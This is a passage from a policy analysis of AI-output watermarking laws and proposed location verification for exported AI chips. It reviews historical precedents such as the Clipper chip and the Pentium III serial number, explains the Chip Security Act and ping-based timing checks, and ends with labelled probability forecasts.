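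Unmarked forgeries do more harm if viewers take a missing mark as a sign that content is genuine, and they may. Ashley Casovan, who directs an AI governance centre at the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, doubts that people understand the change from judging content for themselves to looking for a verified symbol. A detector that finds no mark can accurately report "no mark found", but a green tick would mislead people in the cases where deception matters most. The case for the laws is strong when the aim is to measure and sort ordinary content, but weak when it is to protect voters from a determined forger.

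### Forecasts

The percentages below are judgements based on the earlier schemes, not calculations.

- **Adoption of picture marks, by 31 December 2027: 85%.** Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft will all put both a signed record and a watermark in pictures from their main consumer generators in the EU by default. This follows the bargain rule, since such marks take nothing visible away from most customers. The forecast fails if any of the four drops a layer or never adds it.
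- **Adoption of text marks, by 31 December 2027: 65%.** OpenAI will still not mark ChatGPT's text by default for ordinary American users. The bargain rule points this way because some customers would leave for an unmarked rival. A federal or state duty to mark text, or a decision to use one system worldwide, would prove it wrong.
- **Labels on platforms, by 31 December 2027: 70%.** If Indicator or another tester repeats the 2026 audit with at least 200 items from three or more companies' tools, the five platforms together will label fewer than 80% of them. Platforms gain little from labels, so the bargain rule predicts slow progress even with California's duty in force.
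- **Survival, by 31 December 2028: 80%.** Independent testers will have shown that they can remove SynthID from most pictures in a sample without obvious damage, and Google will still be adding the mark. The detector rule predicts the break, now that the public can query the detector. DVD encryption shows that companies can keep using a broken scheme for years.
- **Coverage, by 31 December 2027: 70%.** In any published sample of at least 100 deceptive AI videos or pictures that fact-checkers collected during the year, fewer than half will carry a mark that a public tool can read. The precedent is digital tape, whose copy limits failed because people had an unmarked way to do the same thing.
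- **EU enforcement, by 31 December 2027: 25%.** An authority will have publicly fined a company for failing to mark output under Article 50(2). The binding rule suggests that large companies will mostly comply, and the feasibility clause gives the others a defence.
- **EU law, on 31 December 2028: 90%.** Providers will still have a legal duty to add machine-readable marks. Once studios and manufacturers had settled on a common signal, the American video recorder law outlasted the recorders themselves.
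- **California, on 31 December 2027: 65%.** Large platforms will be under an enforceable state duty to show provenance data. The broadcast flag failed for want of authority from Congress. A state legislature does not need that authority, but a federal court or Congress can still override it.

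## Identity, limits and location checks in chips

Laws on marking AI output do little to constrain someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The chips that train and run the largest models are easier to regulate, because very few companies make them. American lawmakers want exporters of those chips to be able to show that the chips have not ended up in China. Governments and companies have tried before to build identifiers or controls into chips, and three well-known attempts went badly.

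### Three earlier attempts

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The administration made Clipper a voluntary federal standard in 1994 and ordered thousands of phones that used it. Security experts and privacy advocates objected that the built-in access would weaken the encryption, according to material on chip tracking from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people outside the government bought the phones, since other encryption products came without a government key, and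 the programme was over by 1996.

In January 1999 Intel announced that its next processor, the Pentium III, would carry a serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would help confirm online shoppers' identities and help companies track their computers. Privacy groups pointed out that websites could use the same number to follow a person from site to site, and within days they called for a boycott. Intel promised to ship the chip with the number switched off, but a German computer magazine soon reported that software could switch it on again. Many PC makers disabled it, and in 2000 Intel said it would leave the number out of its next design.

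The third attempt limited what a chip could do. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up Nvidia's graphics cards, which left video game players short. In February 2021 Nvidia released a card that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. A few weeks later the company published a test version of its software that mistakenly lifted the limit. Nvidia extended the limit to more cards that spring, and miners recovered the lost speed in stages. Hackers who stole Nvidia's internal files in February 2022 demanded that it drop the limit. By May, mining programs could run the affected cards at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limit.

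Clipper and the Pentium III number fit the bargain rule, since buyers were expected to accept a feature that mainly served somebody else. Printer makers had avoided that problem by not telling their customers about the dots. The mining limit fits the detector rule, because the detector was inside a card that the miner owned. The limit lasted about 15 months against people who made money by defeating it, which gives some idea of how long similar limits would last. A location check has an advantage over the mining limit, because the test of whether a reply is good enough runs on a server that the chip's owner does not control.

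### Why governments want to know where chips are

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The interview does not name the estimate's source. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher interviewed, mentions statistical models of smuggling by the research groups Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security.

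Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such figures are, because researchers know only about detected smuggling. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling is still hidden, and ten times the known one if 90% is. The same evidence can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of five, so 450,000 is best read as a rough indication of scale.

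AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. At that price, about $37,500 a chip, 450,000 chips would be worth roughly $17 billion.

Two features of the trade help smugglers, according to Feldgoise. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made elsewhere, so American police have few chances to intercept them. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several routes, including purchases by universities, shipment through Southeast Asia,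 and $4.6 billion of chip imports by a company already under American scrutiny. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and customer visits. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained, and a chip leaves no trail once a shell company has resold it.

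### Timing a reply from the chip

Ping-based location verification times a chip's reply to a message to calculate the farthest the chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

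Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip in kilometres satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Timing replies to several servers gives a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

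The closer a server is to China, the faster a chip must reply to show that it is outside the country. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a server in Singapore can rule out China for any chip that replies within about 19 milliseconds. Ordinary internet connections in Singapore and southern Malaysia should manage that easily. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves almost no room for ordinary delays.

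Those delays are the main source of error. Cables do not run in straight lines, traffic may pass through a distant hub, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to compute its signature, all of which make the chip seem farther away than it is. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, which removes most of the effect of congestion but not the effect of an indirect cable route. More rarely, the chip can seem closer than it is. This can happen if the server subtracts too much for the chip's computing time, or if part of the route uses radio or newer hollow fibre, which carry signals almost as fast as light in empty space. At that speed the bound for 10 milliseconds grows to 1,500 km, so a cautious regulator would use the larger circle.

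Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles (32 km) for the best achievable accuracy, which corresponds to a third of a millisecond. That is accurate enough to tell most countries apart but not two neighbouring data centres.

A fast reply shows that a device with the right key was inside the circle at that moment, but not who was using the chip or for what. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips pass every location check because they are in Malaysia. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) treat remote access as an easier way round the controls than moving hardware. BIS issued rules on remote access in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To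 Combat GPU Smuggling*, writes that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

A slow or missing reply shows much less about where a chip is. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or in a data centre deliberately kept off the internet. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 chips abroad and smugglers have taken 2,000 of them, none of which answers. If 3% of the other 98,000 also fail to confirm their location, that adds 2,940 chips, and only about 40% of the chips that fail the check are smuggled. Looking at customers instead of single chips gives better results, because smugglers move chips by the hundred. Investigators have far more reason to visit a customer whose order of 2,000 chips has never answered since delivery than to follow up 2,000 scattered failures.

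Satellite positioning would be more precise, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) prefers timing in its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* because a satellite position is easier to fake than an early reply. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports that engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a chip from an earlier generation, and AI Frontiers reports that a firmware update could add it to chips.

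People with physical control of a chip may be able to tamper with the check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each graphics processing unit (GPU, the usual type of AI chip) by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. The method, which resembles identifying a camera from its sensor noise, recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Phones of the same model later caused trouble for camera identification, so tests on thousands of identical GPUs would be much stronger evidence.

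### Inspections, company reports and limits on use

CSET's researchers compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite positioning or timing. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four conditions. The rest fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar is more open to video inspections in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS implementation guide that includes them among the methods a government could put in place within about a year.

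The CSET team then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. The result probably does not depend on one guess about prices, though any such model also rests on assumptions about how smugglers would react. The team still considers inspections a useful supplement, especially after a timing check has raised suspicion. An inspector can find chips that are not connected to any network, which a timing server cannot locate.

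Inspections work best with little warning, because a customer who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or hide others. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason.

A company can also declare where its chips are. This attestation costs little and works for data centres that stay offline. The statement may be false, as with signed records of origin. A false declaration to BIS can lead to prosecution, so attestations may work for established companies with assets in the United States, but they are much weaker for a shell company that will soon be dissolved.

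Some proposals would go further and limit what a chip can do. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes established methods that can restrict where a chip works. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, plans a bill that would require operators of advanced GPUs to have a licence, which a chip would have to verify before connecting. A location check only traces a chip, so a mistaken failure leads to a phone call, but a mistaken failure of a licence check could shut down computers at a hospital or bank. Blocking also lets a chip's owner see at once whether an attempt to get round the restriction has worked, as the mining limit did.

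### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill covered chips in two categories of the American export control list. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it named export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and authentication software as possible mechanisms. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. An earlier Commerce Department rule had already given some data centre operators easier access to chips if they could verify that the chips had not left the approved country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that the rule explicitly named timing as one way to do so. In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the wider framework that included this rule.

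The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a blogger without legal training, quotes the bill's main provisions. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted them illegally, as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits and timing-based checks would also count. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to accept.

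The committee's version gives everyone more time than the original did.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting problems to BIS | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
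| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Commerce must impose it | Commerce may impose it, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic duty would have to be in place by December 2027, and a stronger one might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow, given how quickly AI is advancing. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random and that the bill allows Commerce to record the location and user of each exported chip but doesn't require it. Rehman seems right about the text on both points. Commerce could fix the first problem by issuing a rule, since nothing in the quoted definition prevents surprise visits.

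The reporting rule is stricter than the choice of mechanisms. Companies would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would have to report a chip that stops responding even without evidence of a crime, so smugglers could not avoid a report just by unplugging chips. Most of the reports could concern faults, as in the example of 100,000 chips, so BIS would need staff to sort them.

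By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips for China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines. Beijing denounced the effort as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

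On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, since the leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but by 4 December its negotiators had not released the final text, and measures can still be dropped until they do. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got an earlier chip measure removed from the defence bill.

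### Whether the checks are feasible and worth having

Supporters argue that the bill asks for little. CAIS Action Fund points out that it prescribes no technology, that audits would accommodate data centres with no internet connection, and that companies hold the location data and notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of a problem. It also rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip, because a location check does not decrypt anything. The two devices do differ in that way, but Clipper also failed commercially, because buyers did not want a product with a feature that served the American government. Foreign buyers of AI chips might feel the same about a check that makes the chip report to an American company.

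In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American chip makers' trade body that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. Foster said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

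Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has published an account of those talks. The other evidence still supports Foster more than the trade body. Engineers have run the timing check on existing chips, the IAPS paper found it cheap, and Nvidia now promotes its own location tool to customers. The association may have used "untested" to mean that nobody had run the check on every exported chip through several layers of resellers. That would be accurate, and it is much harder than showing that the method works on a few chips.

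The bill's critics make a stronger case against the value of location checks than against their feasibility. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. The essay also questions whether real-time tracking would work at scale, but that objection only partly applies because the bill does not require real-time tracking. The first objection identifies a real limit, because a location check can show BIS that a chip has left Singapore but cannot replace vetting the customers who stay there.

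Feldgoise says the checks would generate leads, which would help BIS investigate and write better rules, and would force smugglers to spend money on getting round them. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling this would deter unknowable. The goal, in this view, is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since no enforcement can stop smuggling completely. By that standard, a check that careful smugglers can defeat may still be worthwhile, especially if it costs little. But unlike the careless forgers whom printer dots catch, everyone who smuggles AI chips by the thousand will know about the location check, because Congress debated it for a year and a half.

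### Backdoor accusations, hidden trackers and Nvidia's software

In the summer of 2025, soon after Cotton introduced the bill, China's internet regulator called in Nvidia over what it described as "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator published no evidence of either function.

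Nvidia denied the accusation and also opposed the American proposals. In a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find and exploit them. Security experts had made the same argument about Clipper. It applies most strongly to a remote shutdown function, since anyone who obtained the means to trigger it could disable a data centre. An attacker would gain much less from a location check that only answers a server. The episode still shows that such features could hurt sales, because Chinese officials do not need proof of a backdoor to discourage purchases.

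Meanwhile, American investigators were tracking chips without using the chips' own hardware. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China. These trackers need no law on chip design and no cooperation from buyers, and they can reveal a diversion while the goods are still moving. But they cover only shipments investigators already suspect, and smugglers who know about them can search the boxes.

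In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets data centre operators monitor and locate their GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays. Installation was optional until late 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent GPUs to others, known as "neocloud" providers. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to providers that refused. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number smugglers reportedly took to China in two years. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest GPU generations.

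The timing of the announcement suggests that pressure helped. It came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Some customers have a reason to accept the tool anyway. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would install it if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud providers there must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The DVD licence secured manufacturers' cooperation in the same way.

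### Forecasts for chips

Location checks have a more favourable supply chain than any earlier scheme except the printer dots. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon holding much of the rest. A rule that binds a few firms can therefore cover nearly every new American-designed chip.

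Buyers have a stronger motive to evade chip tracking than they had with any of these schemes. A person who copied a film saved the price of a disc, whereas a smuggler's customer may be a company that cannot lawfully buy the chips at any price. Buyers also have unmarked alternatives, since hundreds of thousands of chips are already in China, some Chinese companies make their own, and others rent computing power abroad. The percentages are again judgements rather than calculations.

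- There is an 80% chance that the Chip Security Act, or a provision that requires exporters to verify where AI chips are, becomes law by 31 January 2027. Congress has usually passed narrow rules that the main manufacturer had stopped fighting, such as the one for video recorders. A late deal that removes the chip measures from the defence bill would prove this wrong.
- There is a 45% chance that Commerce has a rule in force by 31 December 2027 that requires a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The deadline in the committee's text falls at about that time, and the department would have to write a technical rule for an industry that sells through many intermediaries.
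- If such a rule is in force by the end of 2028, there is an 85% chance that it lets exporters comply without ping-based checks, for example by inspections. The bill's text already leaves the choice open, and the Audio Home Recording Act and the EU's AI Act also allowed equivalent methods.
- There is a 50% chance that Nvidia reports at least one million GPUs under Fleet Intelligence, or a successor, by 31 December 2027. The bargain rule supports growth, because buyers want chips and Nvidia can refuse to supply them. Nvidia could also decide that the number no longer helps it and stop publishing one.
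- There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2028 prosecutors, journalists or researchers will have documented chips that reached China although a required check reported them as being somewhere else, and that the check will still be in use. The mining limit lasted about 15 months against people with far less to gain. DVD encryption shows that a broken scheme can stay in place for years if its licence still binds the honest companies.
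- There is a 35% chance that by the same date US prosecutors publicly credit a location check with starting a smuggling case. Checks will probably produce leads, but investigators may keep quiet about them, as they have about the printer dots.
- There is only a 5% chance that by 31 December 2028 American law requires AI chips to stop working without a valid licence or an approved location. Clipper, the Pentium III number and the Hollings bill all met opposition from buyers or the computer industry, and a remote shutdown would give foreign customers a much better reason to object than any of those did.
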